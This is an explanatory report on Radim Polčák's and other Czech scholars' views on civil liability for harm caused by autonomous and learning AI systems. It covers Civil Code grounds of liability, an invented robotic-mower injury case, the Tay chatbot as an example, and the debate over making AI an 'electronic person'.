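# Radim Polčák on legal liability for harms caused by autonomous systems and AI

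## Who Polčák is and how the law decides who pays for damage

Radim Polčák is a Czech legal theorist and professor of technology law at Masaryk University in Brno. Since 2018 he has written on who should pay when an autonomous system causes damage. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, is a machine or program that works relatively independently of human will, usually because it has learned its behaviour from data.

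When damage occurs, courts usually look for a person who acted wrongly or, failing that, for the person who ran, owned or sold the thing involved. Learning machines make both searches harder. In *Jaký je ideální model odpovědnosti za autonomní systém?*, the Czech lawyer Tomíšek attributes this to the design of these systems and the volume of data they take in, which make damage difficult to predict and prevent, and its cause difficult to establish afterwards.

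### Career and texts

Polčák came to AI liability from private law and legal theory. According to his Masaryk University profile, *prof. JUDr. Radim Polčák, Ph.D*, he earned a doctorate in commercial law in 2005. He completed his habilitation (the Czech qualification for a senior academic post) in 2012 and became a professor in 2022, both in the theory of law. He works at the law faculty's Institute of Law and Technology and is a vice-rector of the university. From October 2017 to March 2018 he was a Special Adviser to the European Commission on robotics and data protection policy, and his first article on AI liability came out later in 2018. He has sat on the Legislative Council of the Czech government since 2022.

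His texts that bear on liability, nearly all in Czech, are these:

- Polčák (2018), in *Odpovědnost umělé inteligence a informační útvary bez právní subjektivity*, discusses whether autonomous systems need liability legislation of their own. The article appeared in issue 11 of *Bulletin advokacie*, the journal of the Czech Bar Association. It also considers a use for data trusts, arrangements in which someone manages data for a set purpose or for beneficiaries. The English version of the title has "information trusts" instead.
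- A chapter on whether an autonomous system can have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, followed in a volume honouring the Brno jurist Jan Hurdík. There Polčák (2021), in *K otázce subjektivity autonomních systémů*, goes back to a dispute between Karl Engliš and Hans Kelsen over whether purpose belongs in law.
- "Protiprávní jednání a škoda online" (2021), again in *Bulletin advokacie*, deals with unlawful conduct and damage online.
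- "Soukromoprávní odpovědnost za kyberútok" (2022), in the same journal, deals with private-law liability for a cyberattack.
- *Právo informačních technologií*, a textbook of information technology law, reached its second edition in 2024 with 988 pages and a chapter on AI. It has fourteen authors, Polčák first among them, and the university's citation does not divide the chapters between them.

He has also lectured on the subject. Masaryk University lists a 2018 talk on AI liability and the future of Industry 4.0, and he gave talks titled *AI Liability* in 2019 and 2022.

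### Damage, cause and fault

Suppose a dog bites a passer-by and tears her coat. To get money from the dog's owner, she must first have suffered damage. Czech lawyers call loss in property *škoda*, which covers both actual loss and lost profit (section 2952 of the Civil Code). Pain and other harm outside property form a separate category. The person responsible must compensate for such harm only if the parties agreed on it or a statute provides for it, as section 2958 does for bodily injury.

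Her claim also requires causation, which means that the bite must have torn the coat, not a nail in the fence. The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays unclear, and the claimant normally bears it. If nobody saw the incident and the court cannot tell whether the dog was involved, she loses.

What she has to prove about the owner depends on the type of liability. Under fault-based liability, he pays only if he acted wrongly, either on purpose or through negligence, for instance by leaving the gate open. Under strict liability, he pays because he keeps the dog, even if he had locked the gate. Czech writers also call these subjective and objective liability. *AI liability*, a set of Masaryk University teaching slides by Zolnercikova, gives both pairs of terms.

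Presumed fault lies between them. The owner is still liable only for negligence, but the court presumes he was negligent unless he proves otherwise. This changes little if everyone knows how the dog got out, but it decides the case if no one can find out, because the owner then loses for lack of proof, rather than the victim. Presumed fault is probably the most important of the basic concepts for machines whose behaviour is hard to reconstruct.

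Under Czech law, a person generally has to pay for damage only if they were at fault. Section 2895 imposes liability regardless of fault only where a statute specifically provides for it. Under section 2911, if someone causes damage by breaching a statutory duty, the court presumes negligence, so the victim does not have to prove it. The court does not presume intention, and the victim must still prove the breach, the damage and the causal link.

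The Code also contains presumptions that nobody can rebut, and it uses different wording for the two kinds. The Czech text, *občanský zákoník*, uses *má se za to* for rebuttable presumptions and *platí, že* for irrebuttable ones. The English translation, *Civil Code*, uses "is presumed" and "is conclusively presumed" respectively.

The owner of an ordinary pet dog pays for a bite under section 2933 even if the dog had strayed or someone else was minding it. But if the dog guards a business or helps a person with a disability, section 2934 lets the owner avoid paying by proving that he supervised it with the necessary care, or that such care would not have prevented the bite.

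### The grounds that could reach a machine

According to *IEL Tort Law Czech Republic*, the Civil Code (Act 89/2012) has been in force since 1 January 2014 and ended the split between the separate liability rules of the old civil and commercial codes. None of the grounds in the table mentions AI, but each could apply to damage that a machine causes, depending on what the machine is, who uses it and for what purpose.

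| Ground | Sections | Who pays | Is fault necessary? | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of a statutory duty | 2910–2911 | The person who breached the duty | Yes, but the court presumes negligence | Proof that he was not negligent |
| Operational activity | 2924 | Operator of a business or other facility run for gain | No | Proof of all the care one can reasonably require |
| Particularly hazardous operation | 2925 | Operator | No | Proof of force majeure from outside, the victim's own conduct, or a third person's unavoidable conduct |
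| Vehicles | 2927–2932 | Operator; the owner if no one can identify the operator | No | None for causes within the operation; for others, proof that every effort one can require would not have prevented the damage |
| Animals | 2933–2935 | Owner, together with any keeper or user | No | Proof of care, for working and assistance animals only; also proof that a third person took the animal and the owner could not reasonably have prevented it |
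| Defective thing used to perform an obligation | 2936 | The person performing | No | None in the section itself |
| Thing that causes damage by itself | 2937 | The person who should have supervised it; failing that, the owner | The victim need not prove any | Proof of due supervision |
| Defective product | 2939–2943 | Producer, brand owner and importer; in some cases the supplier | No | A closed list, including the state of scientific knowledge |

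Section 2910, the general rule, applies only if a human being or a company broke a duty. Such a duty is often easy to find, because section 2900 obliges everyone, where the circumstances or the usages of private life require it, to act so as to prevent unreasonable harm to the life, body, freedom or property of others. Professionals are held to a stricter standard. Under section 2912, the court presumes negligence if someone takes on work that calls for special knowledge or skill and then fails to apply it, so a developer or a hospital would have trouble pleading ordinary ignorance.

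The general rule protects absolute rights, such as ownership, which hold against everybody. But a person who has lost only money, without injury or property damage, has to point to a statutory duty meant to protect the right in question.

#### Businesses and hazardous operations

Section 2924 seems to suit a company's robots, since it covers damage from the activity itself, from a thing used in it and from its effects on the surroundings. But Masaryk University's *Nahrada skody*, another set of teaching slides, says the activity must be economic, reasonably continuous and to some extent planned or organised, and is typically carried out for profit. Running a guesthouse qualifies, so section 2924 could cover a robot vacuum cleaner used there but not the same one used in a family home, because living in a home is not such an activity.

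Fault is formally irrelevant here, but the defence of reasonable care brings the rule close to presumed fault. *Operator's Liability for Damages Resulting from Business Operations*, a summary by the law firm Lynx, describes a Constitutional Court case about how much care is enough. A farmer's bale of hay rolled down a meadow and hit a car, injuring people inside. The courts found that the bale could not have started rolling unaided and that some unidentified outside influence had set it in motion. But an outside influence does not by itself free the operator from liability, which depends on the preventive measures he had taken. The same test would presumably apply to a company whose robot caused damage after an unexplained input.

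Section 2925 removes the defence of care altogether. It applies where nobody can reasonably exclude serious damage in advance even by taking due care, and the court presumes this of operations run in a factory-like manner or with explosive or similarly dangerous substances. Taken literally, the first test might describe quite a few learning systems, but the case law developed around other kinds of hazard. epravo.cz's *Ke škodě způsobené provozem zvlášť nebezpečným dle občanského zákoníku* ties the concept mainly to natural forces that people cannot fully control even with all available science and technology. In case 25 Cdo 1152/2021, over damage to forests from sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, the appeal court had applied section 2924. epravo.cz's *Náhrada škody způsobené vypouštěním emisí při průmyslové činnosti* reports that the Supreme Court found that plants burning fossil fuels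 in general show the features of a particularly hazardous operation. A program that approves loans has little in common with a power station, so a claimant would find it hard to bring one under section 2925.

The section also has a rule for uncertain causes, which could matter a good deal for opaque machines. If the operation clearly increased the danger of damage by a significant amount, but other causes are also plausible, the court makes the operator pay in proportion to the probability that the operation caused the damage. If that probability is 60 per cent and the loss is 100,000 crowns, the victim gets 60,000. Under the ordinary approach to causation, she would get nothing unless she proved that the operation caused her loss.

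#### Vehicles, things and products

The Code makes a vehicle's operator liable for damage regardless of who is driving, so the absence of a driver changes less than one might expect. The operator cannot avoid liability if the cause of the damage originated in the vehicle's operation. A brake failure is such a cause, and a failure of the driving software seems to be one too. If the operator is unknown, section 2930 treats the owner as the operator, and the owner cannot rebut this. If someone uses the vehicle without the operator's knowledge or against the operator's will, that person pays instead of the operator. If the operator's negligence made that use possible, the two are jointly liable.

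Section 2937 is the ground of liability whose wording best fits an autonomous machine, because it covers a thing that causes damage "by itself" (*sama od sebe*). Whoever should have supervised the thing pays for the damage unless he proves that he did not neglect that supervision. The section gives no guidance on what counts as due supervision of a machine that people bought so that they would not have to watch it. Section 2936 is stricter on the person using the machine. Anyone who uses a defective thing to perform an obligation to another person pays for the damage the defect causes, and the rule expressly extends to health care. A clinic could not avoid liability by showing that it chose its equipment carefully, though the patient would still have to show a defect.

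Product liability lets the victim claim against the producer instead of the user. A product is defective if it is not as safe as one can reasonably expect, given its presentation, its intended purpose and the time when it reached the market. The victim does not have to prove that the producer was careless. If she cannot identify the producer, she can claim against any supplier who fails to name the producer or his own supplier within a month.

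Two defences in section 2942 are especially relevant to machines that keep learning after they are sold. The producer is not liable if, in all the circumstances, one can reasonably suppose that the defect did not exist when he placed the product on the market or that it arose later. He is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The rules apply only to products that are movable things, and they cover damage to property only above the equivalent of 500 euros. They exclude damage to the product itself and to things used mainly for business.

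These product rules implement a 1985 EU directive, which a new directive replaces for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to epravo.cz's *Nová směrnice o odpovědnosti za vadné výrobky (PLD)*. The Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade submitted a draft amendment of the Code to the government on 23 December 2025, according to epravo.cz's *Problematické aspekty změn v úpravě odpovědnosti za škodu způsobenou vadou výrobku* (2026).

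#### Several defendants and contractual waivers

Several of these grounds can apply to a single accident. The producer may be liable for a defect, for example, and a business for its operations. When several people owe compensation, the victim can as a rule claim the whole sum from any of them (section 2915), and they then settle among themselves according to their part in the damage (section 2916). If circumstances on the victim's side contributed to the damage, the compensation is reduced proportionately (section 2918).

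Contracts can exclude or limit liability only in some cases. Under section 2898, a court disregards any advance agreement that excludes or limits compensation for harm to a person's natural rights, such as life and health, or for harm caused intentionally or by gross negligence. It also disregards a clause in which the weaker party gives up in advance compensation for any harm, so a software company could not use its licence terms to block a consumer's claim.

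## Fault or strict liability when a machine has taught itself

The Civil Code's grounds for liability differ in how much a victim has to show about the inner workings of the thing that hurt her. *Umělá inteligence*, the AI chapter in the textbook Polčák leads, explains why those workings are hard to show when the machine learns. The chapter has no named author, so one cannot credit Polčák alone with the analysis, but its main example comes from an article he published in the journal *Soudce* in 2024.

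### How a machine comes to write its own code

Polčák starts from the EU's 2024 AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. He calls the definition hard to understand, but identifies two features in it that matter to lawyers, autonomy and adaptability, and adds a third, the lack of explainability.

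Autonomy is the reason anyone wants such systems, since a machine that works without human intervention can replace human labour.

Adaptability concerns where the machine's behaviour comes from. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions that the machine carries out. In machine learning, the programmer writes only the code for learning and specifies what the system should learn and from which data. The system then uses that data to produce its own operating code.

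Machine learning produces a complex set of settings for a huge number of variables. *Umělá inteligence* compares them to the neurons in a human brain, whose activity we can observe from outside without being able to work out how a given stimulus leads to a given response. The programmer therefore cannot say afterwards why the system did what it did. According to the chapter, this becomes a legal problem whenever a rule requires someone to prove how the system works or requires the deployer to inform others about it.

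Tomíšek gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a country where pedestrians strictly obey red lights, then causes an accident in another where they treat a red light more as advice to look around. Investigators may be unable to tell whether the car learned the behaviour that caused the accident from the manufacturer's training, from use in unusual traffic, or from the normal behaviour of people where its owner was entitled to drive it. The manufacturer might be to blame in the first case, but possibly nobody is in the last.

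The chapter's claim about explainability is probably a little too absolute. Šustek and Šolc (2025), in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, report partial progress towards explainable systems, sometimes with reduced performance, though they doubt that full transparency is possible. This progress helps a victim only if the system can explain the output that injured her.

It also matters whether the machine is still learning. Under the AI Act's definition, a system *may* adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the definition also covers systems that finish learning before they go on sale. If someone recorded the inputs, an expert could feed them to such a system again and see whether it repeats the mistake. But if a system has kept changing since the accident, the version that caused it may no longer exist.

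### Tay and the data it learned from

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that wrote and published short messages on Twitter. It learned from the network's most popular posts and kept adjusting to the reactions its own posts received. It began producing mostly hateful messages, along with some misleading ones. Microsoft took it down and tried to repair it, but the second attempt went much worse, so Microsoft shut it down permanently.

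*Umělá inteligence* stresses that the Microsoft engineers who built Tay were among the best in the world. With exactly the same programming, Tay would have sounded like a distinguished philologist if the most popular posts on Twitter had been about Greek philosophy. The chapter therefore attributes the difference entirely to the environment that supplied the data.

This is a good argument against looking for a faulty line of code, but it does not show that Microsoft was not at fault. The company chose Twitter as the source and popularity as the goal, and it let the bot keep learning from strangers in public. A claimant could call any of these choices negligent. Her case would be stronger for the second launch, because by then Microsoft had seen what could happen.

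Polčák had already used Tay as an example in 2018. According to Tomíšek's summary, he then also counted targeted conduct by some Twitter users among the causes. The textbook leaves these users out. The difference can matter in court, because a third person's unavoidable conduct is a defence even to liability for a particularly hazardous operation.

### Supervising a machine bought to work alone

Animals and ordinary machines can also cause damage relatively independently of human will, so the liability rules for them are an obvious source of analogies. But *Umělá inteligence* notes that people acquire autonomous machines for a different reason. Someone gets a dog mainly to spend free time with it and a car to ride in it, but gets an autonomous mower mainly because it works without its owner's attention or presence.

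This makes a duty of supervision awkward. Someone who has to watch his robotic mower loses most of the benefit of having one, whereas a dog owner can keep an eye on his dog and still get most of what he wanted from it. The problem is most acute under section 2937, which covers things that cause damage by themselves, because due supervision is the defence there.

Tomíšek reports the doubts of two other Czech lawyers, Krausová and Mikeš. Krausová finds it hard to say how much supervision the law requires and to separate damage that originates inside the system from damage caused by an outside stimulus such as faulty data. Mikeš thinks the required standard may be impossible to meet. Tomíšek would apply the section only to physical systems that are clearly not meant to run unsupervised, which would exclude the mower.

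Šustek and Šolc avoid the difficulty by reading "supervision" more broadly, as the care one can expect of a diligent person given the nature of the thing and the circumstances. For an AI system, this typically includes hardware maintenance, software updates and adequate cybersecurity. For high-risk systems, they also look to the deployer's duties under the AI Act, such as assigning human oversight and monitoring the system.

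Theirs is probably the better reading. The owner of a roof supervises it by having it inspected now and then, and nobody expects him to watch it. But this reading also means that an owner who maintains his machine properly pays nothing if it injures someone because of what it has learned. In practice, the section then comes close to presumed fault. Most legal scholars, including Šustek and Šolc, call it strict liability with a defence, while one commentary treats it as fault-based.

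### What Polčák proposed in 2018

The best account of Polčák's 2018 argument about special legislation comes from Tomíšek, who cites the version in a Karlovy Vary conference volume.

According to Tomíšek, Polčák wanted the EU to act because these systems would circulate throughout its internal market. He proposed a directly applicable regulation that would limit manufacturers' liability, much as EU law already does for internet service providers, and a guarantee fund to cover damage for which nobody is liable. Polčák thought it unrealistic to introduce new grounds of liability into the member states' very different legal systems. His proposal also covered administrative and criminal liability.

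He also expected manufacturers to deal with liability mostly through insurance. Manufacturers would be partly protected from liability and the fund would pay for what remained, so this is neither fault-based nor strict liability in the usual sense. Tomíšek attributes no view to him on whether the person who *uses* the machine should be liable without fault.

Polčák described the model for this shield in more detail three years later, in his article on online damage in Bulletin advokacie (2021). A hosting service, such as a social network, shares liability for a user's unlawful conduct only if it knew or should have known about it. Polčák traces this rule to the American *Sony Betamax* case of 1984, in which a film studio tried to keep a video recorder off the market because people could use it to infringe copyright. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder also had substantial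 lawful uses. Justice Blackmun dissented, partly because a blanket exemption gave Sony no reason to design a recorder that made infringement harder.

By 2021 Polčák saw European courts and legislators moving towards Blackmun's position. He wrote that hosting services now have almost perfect control over their virtual environments and can predict their users' behaviour fairly accurately. He had reservations about the trend, mainly because filtering interferes with privacy and free speech.

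The same objection applies to the liability shield he had proposed for manufacturers, at least if they keep control of their machines after selling them. For online platforms, Polčák derives a "test of control" from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The court treated Uber as a transport provider because it controls the ride and instructs its drivers, but treated Airbnb as an intermediary because it has less control over the rental. If one extended this test to learning machines, a manufacturer that updates its mowers every week and collects their data would resemble Uber and have a weak claim to a shield.

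In the 2021 article, Polčák also sees less need for new law and treats online damage mostly as a matter of fitting new facts into existing categories. In one of his examples, a Shanghai player lent a sword from a computer game to a friend, who sold it for 7,200 yuan. Polčák argues that the loss was real, but that under Czech law the sword would not count as a thing the player owned. The player's rights would depend instead on the contract with the game's operator. People harmed by pure software face a related problem under section 2937 because, as Tomíšek reads the Code, software is not automatically a thing.

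Tomíšek agrees with Polčák that developers' liability needs some limits, but not that a fund is enough to compensate for the remaining harm. If manufacturers finance the fund, operators have no reason to choose safe systems. He would make the operator strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and a fund for uninsured damage. The operator knows how it will use the system and can decide not to use one. For instance, a bank may use a general customer-service program to give investment advice, which the developer could not have foreseen.

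### A mower injures a neighbour

The following case is invented for this report. A family has a self-learning mower that adapts to their garden over the summer. While the family is out, the mower fails to stop for a neighbour weeding along the unfenced boundary and cuts her hand. The family had followed the instructions and installed every update. Nobody can tell whether the mower had learned in this garden to treat movement near the boundary as branches in the wind, or whether its factory training was inadequate.

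The neighbour can easily prove that the mower cut her. She cannot prove why it did not stop. Five grounds probably drop out before that question even arises:

| Ground | What stands in her way | When it could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational activity (2924) | The family is not running a business | If a hotel ran the mower, she would have to prove only that its operation injured her, and the hotel would have to prove reasonable care |
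| Particularly hazardous operation (2925) | She must show a risk of serious damage that even due care cannot reasonably exclude, which is doubtful for a garden mower | If courts applied the section broadly to autonomous systems |
| Vehicles (2927–2932) | The mower moves by itself but does not serve transport | If a driverless car had hit her |
| Animals (2933–2935) | A mower is not an animal, and section 2895 allows strict liability only where a statute provides for it | Only if Parliament passed a similar rule for machines |
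| Defective thing used to perform an obligation (2936) | The family owed her no service | If a firm had agreed to mow her lawn and she could prove a defect |

Under the general rule on fault, she has to prove that the family breached a duty. If they had ignored earlier near misses, she would have a good case, and the court would presume negligence. But here they seem to have done everything that could reasonably be expected, so the claim fails, because the presumption applies only once she has proved a breach. She could also accuse the developer of careless training, but she would need to identify what it did wrong, and the company holds that evidence.

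Her best claim against the family is under section 2937. The mower is a physical thing, and she has to show that the damage came from its internal properties, not from how someone used it. Šustek and Šolc accept that a thing's internal properties can cause damage while it is in use, for instance if the head of an X-ray tube falls on a patient during an examination. An outside influence such as the weather would not defeat her claim either, unless it was the direct act of a person capable of fault.

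The family must then prove due supervision. If that meant watching the mower, they would lose. If it means maintaining and updating it, which is more likely, they can probably win by producing the update log. A family without records would be in a weaker position.

That leaves the producer, against whom the neighbour must prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. Šustek and Šolc are pessimistic about such claims, arguing that a certain error rate is inherent in AI and is no more a defect than a car's braking distance. Moreover, one can usually infer a malfunction only from the wrong output, which might equally be an ordinary error. This seems right for a program that suggests diagnoses but less convincing for a mower, because the test for a defect is the safety one can reasonably expect, and people can expect a mower not to run over a hand. A court might well treat the accident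 itself as strong evidence of a defect.

The producer could still argue that the defect arose after the sale, when the mower taught itself to ignore movement at the boundary. Žolnerčíková, in *Autonomous Vehicles Vigilance System*, notes that with intelligent software it is unclear how anyone can prove whether a defect existed when the product left the factory. The neighbour's best reply is probably that a mower that can learn to ignore people was defective from the start. The producer might also plead that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Tomíšek thinks this defence fails for autonomous systems because every manufacturer knows that they can behave unpredictably and cause damage.

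Under the rules for products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, she has a reasonable but expensive claim against the producer and probably no claim against a careful family.

### Whether existing law is enough

Tomíšek believes Czech law already contains most of what his model needs, because section 2925 makes the operator of a particularly hazardous operation strictly liable. He expects courts to be inclined to see autonomous systems as dangerous, and suggests comparing the machine with a human. If a telephone system takes an order for a thousand items when the caller wanted ten, and a human would probably have noticed the mistake, the section should apply.

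By that test the family would have to pay, since a person pushing a mower would have seen the neighbour's hand. But Tomíšek also says that normal use of a robot vacuum cleaner probably carries no high risk of damage, and it is hard to tell whether normal use of a robot mower does. His assurance that victims will always have someone to claim against depends on the answer.

Šustek and Šolc reject this use of section 2925 in medicine because a human works with the system's output, or at least confirms it, and so can correct errors. They also associate "serious damage" with large-scale harm. The first reason does not apply to the mower, since nobody confirms its decisions. The second favours the mower's owner, and it fits better with the Czech case law on natural forces. A household victim therefore cannot count on section 2925.

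Tomíšek wants to extend product liability to pure software, which would help people who lose money through a trading program, for example. But he would also let producers avoid liability by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. If section 2925 does not cover the family, that change would weaken the neighbour's only good claim.

Polčák argues that a producer who is liable whatever it does has no reason to invest in prevention. This seems mistaken. Earlier in the same article, he explains that a rational producer spends on prevention as long as this saves more in expected compensation than it costs. A strictly liable producer also saves compensation whenever it prevents an accident.

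Šustek and Šolc conclude that existing law is sufficient for medical AI. They expect most cases to concern a doctor's mistakes in using the system, such as entering poor data or accepting an output that she should have recognised as wrong. The ordinary standard of medical care covers these. If someone with her expertise could not have detected the error, they apply section 2937. They expect claims based on a defect to be rare.

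This conflicts less with Polčák's case for special legislation than it might appear to. Šustek and Šolc limit their conclusion to a time when clinical practice has no fully autonomous systems, and accept that much greater autonomy might require new rules. Czech healthcare providers must also carry liability insurance. A patient harmed by an undetectable error still gets nothing under section 2937 if the hospital proves proper supervision. That is easier to accept in medicine, where liability usually depends on whether the doctor followed the correct procedure, and patients already bear some unavoidable risks, such as the side effects of drugs. It is harder to accept for the neighbour, who, unlike a patient, never agreed to any treatment and gets no benefit from the mower.

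Another approach is to assign liability to whoever can control the risk. According to Žolnerčíková, most authors agree that the party with the most information, resources and ability to reduce a risk should bear the consequences. For the mower this is surely the producer. Tomíšek generally prefers to hold the operator liable, but he reaches a similar result for consumer devices. If a large electronics company makes a home voice assistant, he thinks the victim should be able to claim directly against the company, which can foresee how people will use it.

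Žolnerčíková doubts that product liability will work for learning software at all, and puts more weight on prevention. She also co-wrote Matejka, Fialová and colleagues (2021), an article from a research project on civil liability for autonomous vehicles. In her own article she proposes technical standards, separate rules for each sector and periodic tests throughout a machine's life, like the monitoring of medical devices. Regular tests could also provide some of the evidence that the neighbour lacks. If the mower had stopped for a dummy hand in April and run over it in August, the neighbour would know roughly when it had learned to ignore people, though the producer could use the same result to argue that the defect arose after the sale.

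## Whether an autonomous system can be a legal person

The neighbour whose hand the mower cut had an uncertain claim against the producer and probably none against the family. Some lawyers have suggested making the machine itself the defendant, but it would first need legal personality. *Umělá inteligence jako nositelka základních práv?* (Drachovska, 2021) quotes the rule in Czech law that only a person can have rights or have a duty enforced against them.

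Being human and being a legal person are different things. Zibner (2018) recalls in *Akceptace právní osobnosti v případě umělé inteligence* that Roman slaves were human beings, but the law treated them as objects. Companies are legal persons without being human. A legislature could therefore make a machine a legal person. Polčák accepts this in a chapter of *Pocta prof. Janu Hurdíkovi k 70. narozeninám* (Ronovská, Havel and Lavický, 2021), but argues that legislatures have no good reason to do so.

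### The electronic person

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long term. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. The Commission did not pursue the idea.

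Alžběta Krausová, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, called for such a status, together with a fund to pay for damage, at a Prague conference in May 2017 (epravo.cz, *LAW FIT 2017*, 2017). Manufacturers and operators would contribute, and the fund would take account of a robot's potential liability over its whole life.

In Radio Prague's *Researcher at Institute for State and Law, Alžběta Krausová, on legal aspects*, Krausová compared the electronic person to a company, an artificial concept that people created because they needed it. She did not want to give robots a right to life or privacy. The concept could help with contracts, since a robot that buys pills for an elderly person requires rules that make the purchase valid. It could also help with damage, where the manufacturer will blame whoever instructed the robot, that person will blame the programming, and the robot will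 have been learning in the meantime. She called the electronic person "one of the possible solutions".

Filip Melzer, a lawyer who spoke at the same conference, thought the existing principles of liability were mostly adequate. They date from the nineteenth century, when the law had to respond to another sudden advance in technology. But he wanted new rules on liability for increased risk, with one person liable to the victim and compulsory insurance settling the balance among the others involved. This would give the victim a single defendant, as Krausová wanted, without creating a new kind of legal person.

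### What would change for the neighbour

If the mower were an electronic person and the neighbour sued it, it could not instruct a lawyer, so the law would have to name someone to represent it, presumably its owner or manufacturer. The neighbour would then face the same people as before, except that they would be defending the mower's money instead of their own.

She would still need a ground of liability. Under a fault-based rule, she would have to show that the mower was negligent, and it is unclear what that would mean. Under a strict liability rule, she would not have to show negligence, but Parliament could just as well impose strict liability on the owner or the producer.

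The biggest difficulty is how the mower would pay compensation. A company's shareholders normally risk only what they have invested, but a working company has income, property and people who act for it. Zibner notes that in practice, rules addressed to companies fall on these people. A mower has no income, and it is the family's property. If the law required every mower to hold 20,000 crowns and the injury cost 300,000, the neighbour would be 280,000 crowns short unless someone else were liable too.

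| | Company | Electronic person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the defendant? | The company | The machine |
| Who acts for it? | Directors and other representatives | Someone whom the law would have to name |
| What pays the victim? | The company's assets and any insurance | Nothing, unless the law requires capital, insurance or a fund |
| Can those behind it avoid paying? | Shareholders usually can, beyond what they invested | Makers and owners could, if the machine's liability replaced theirs |

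Makers and owners could therefore escape liability if the machine's liability replaced theirs, but not if it were added to theirs. The Parliament's clause on electronic persons does not specify which would happen. According to Zibner, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, rejected the idea of electronic persons as an unacceptable moral hazard. Moral hazard means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. If a mower with almost no money were liable instead of its producer, the producer would have less reason to make it safe.

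Krausová's fund is a good answer to the shortage of money, and it could preserve some of the incentive by charging more for dangerous models. But neither benefit requires the mower to be a legal person, since a guarantee fund like the one Polčák proposed in 2018 could pay the neighbour whether or not the mower had that status.

### Property without a person

The second half of the title of Polčák's 2018 article means "information entities without legal personality". The data trusts mentioned in the abstract are presumably an example, since someone can manage data in trust without the trust being a legal person. Polčák does not explain in the abstract how data trusts relate to AI liability.

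Czech law has a similar arrangement for property, the trust fund (*svěřenský fond*). Someone sets property aside for a purpose, and a trustee exercises the ownership rights in his own name but for the fund's account. The fund has no legal personality, although tax law treats it as a separate taxpayer and accounting law as a separate accounting unit. Zibner considers this model for AI. A trustee could sign licences for what the AI produces and collect the fees, but the AI could not be the author, because authorship requires legal personality.

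This may explain why Polčák put the two subjects together, though that is a guess. A trust provides separate assets and a trustee whom a victim can sue, which is much of what people want from an electronic person. Also, if a machine's behaviour depends on the data it learned from, as Tay's did, someone with a legal duty to manage those data would be an obvious person to hold responsible for their quality. The 2021 chapter does not return to data trusts.

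### Zibner's conditions for personality

Zibner wrote his article as a doctoral student at Polčák's institute. He was concerned with authorship, not damage. AI had already produced a portrait in Rembrandt's style and verses of rap that could have had copyright protection if a human had made them, but under section 5 of the Czech Copyright Act only a human being can be an author. Zibner sets five conditions for granting AI just enough personality to be one, ideally all met together:

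- The AI has a function that lets it take part in legal relations, as a company does.
- Section 17(2) of the Civil Code leaves room for it. If someone gives a right or duty to a thing that is not a person, the right or duty passes to the person to whom it belongs by the nature of the case, usually the thing's owner. On a less common reading, the section could allow the thing the fictitious status of a legal person.
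- The law can restrict a non-human person's rights to those that suit its nature.
- The AI interacts with its surroundings, for instance by producing works that enrich human culture.
- Legal persons have a right to personality. Zibner relies on a 2014 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate to refuse registration to a Romanian association.

Zibner concludes that AI can meet all of his criteria. The argument from section 17(2) seems weak, since the section is usually read as pointing to the owner, which makes a new person unnecessary. The Romanian case does not help much either, because the association had members whose wish to organise deserved protection, and a program has no members. Zibner says that he chose the criteria subjectively and that a legislature might not find them sufficient.

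Polčák's conclusion also gives little support to the electronic person as a way of compensating victims. He expects that a status limited to authorship need not raise questions of liability, but he finds the Parliament's version very problematic in Czech law. An electronic person is not human, so it cannot have personality on the same basis as people. The comparison with a company also fails, because no human beings act through an electronic person.

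### Engliš and Kelsen on purpose

Polčák approaches the electronic person through an older dispute between Hans Kelsen and Karel Engliš. Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, is generally regarded as the founder of the normative theory, or pure theory of law. Boháčková (1994), in *Brněnská škola právní a normativní teorie*, dates the theory to Kelsen's 1911 book but adds that František Weyr had published many of its ideas earlier. Weyr taught at the new law faculty in Brno, where most of his colleagues belonged to the resulting Brno school, according to Večeřa (2019). Engliš was an economist and the first rector of Masaryk University.

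Both men accepted what Kelsen called the postulate of purity, which strictly separates the validity of a norm from the truth of a fact. Only another norm can make a norm valid. A parking fine is valid because a by-law provides for it, the by-law is valid because a statute allows it, and so on up to a basic norm (*Grundnorm*) on which the system depends. A fact, such as a shortage of parking spaces, may explain the fine but cannot make it valid.

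Kelsen and Engliš disagreed over whether purpose is one of these excluded facts. Kelsen thought it was, and gave the example of the heart. The purpose of the heart's work is to make blood circulate, and blood circulates because the heart works. He considered this a tautology that described how the body functions and contained no "ought". Engliš replied that the purpose has a further part, because someone *wants* the blood to circulate. Wanting originates in human consciousness and can lead directly to a norm. If a lawmaker wants something and has the power to legislate, that wanting is part of the resulting law.

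Engliš distinguished wanting from duty. *Teleologie Karla Engliše a liberalismus* (2025) quotes Friedrich Hayek, who credited Engliš with a precise distinction between teleological sciences, which deal with purposes, and normative ones. Wanting a child to be looked after is different from having a duty to look after it, but for Engliš the duty presupposes that somebody wants this done.

Kelsen holds that a legal person is only a scheme of meaning (*Deutungsschema*), a set of rights and duties. He treats "human being" as a term from biology and psychology, and considers it ideology to let human uniqueness shape legal concepts. On this view, nothing within the law prevents a machine from having duties, and lawmakers can create electronic persons if they want to. Polčák adds that they could also make a hedgehog or a banana peel a legal person.

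If Engliš is right, a lawyer may also ask what purpose the new legal person would serve. As far as Polčák can tell from the surviving sources, Engliš never argued with Kelsen about the concept of a person, so Polčák extends the argument himself. He argues that people make the law and inevitably project the consequences of their own existence into it, so "human being" can be part of the legal concept of a person without any appeal to metaphysics. His example is section 16 of the Austrian Civil Code, under which every human being has inborn rights and must *therefore* count as a person. The current Czech Code returned to this idea.

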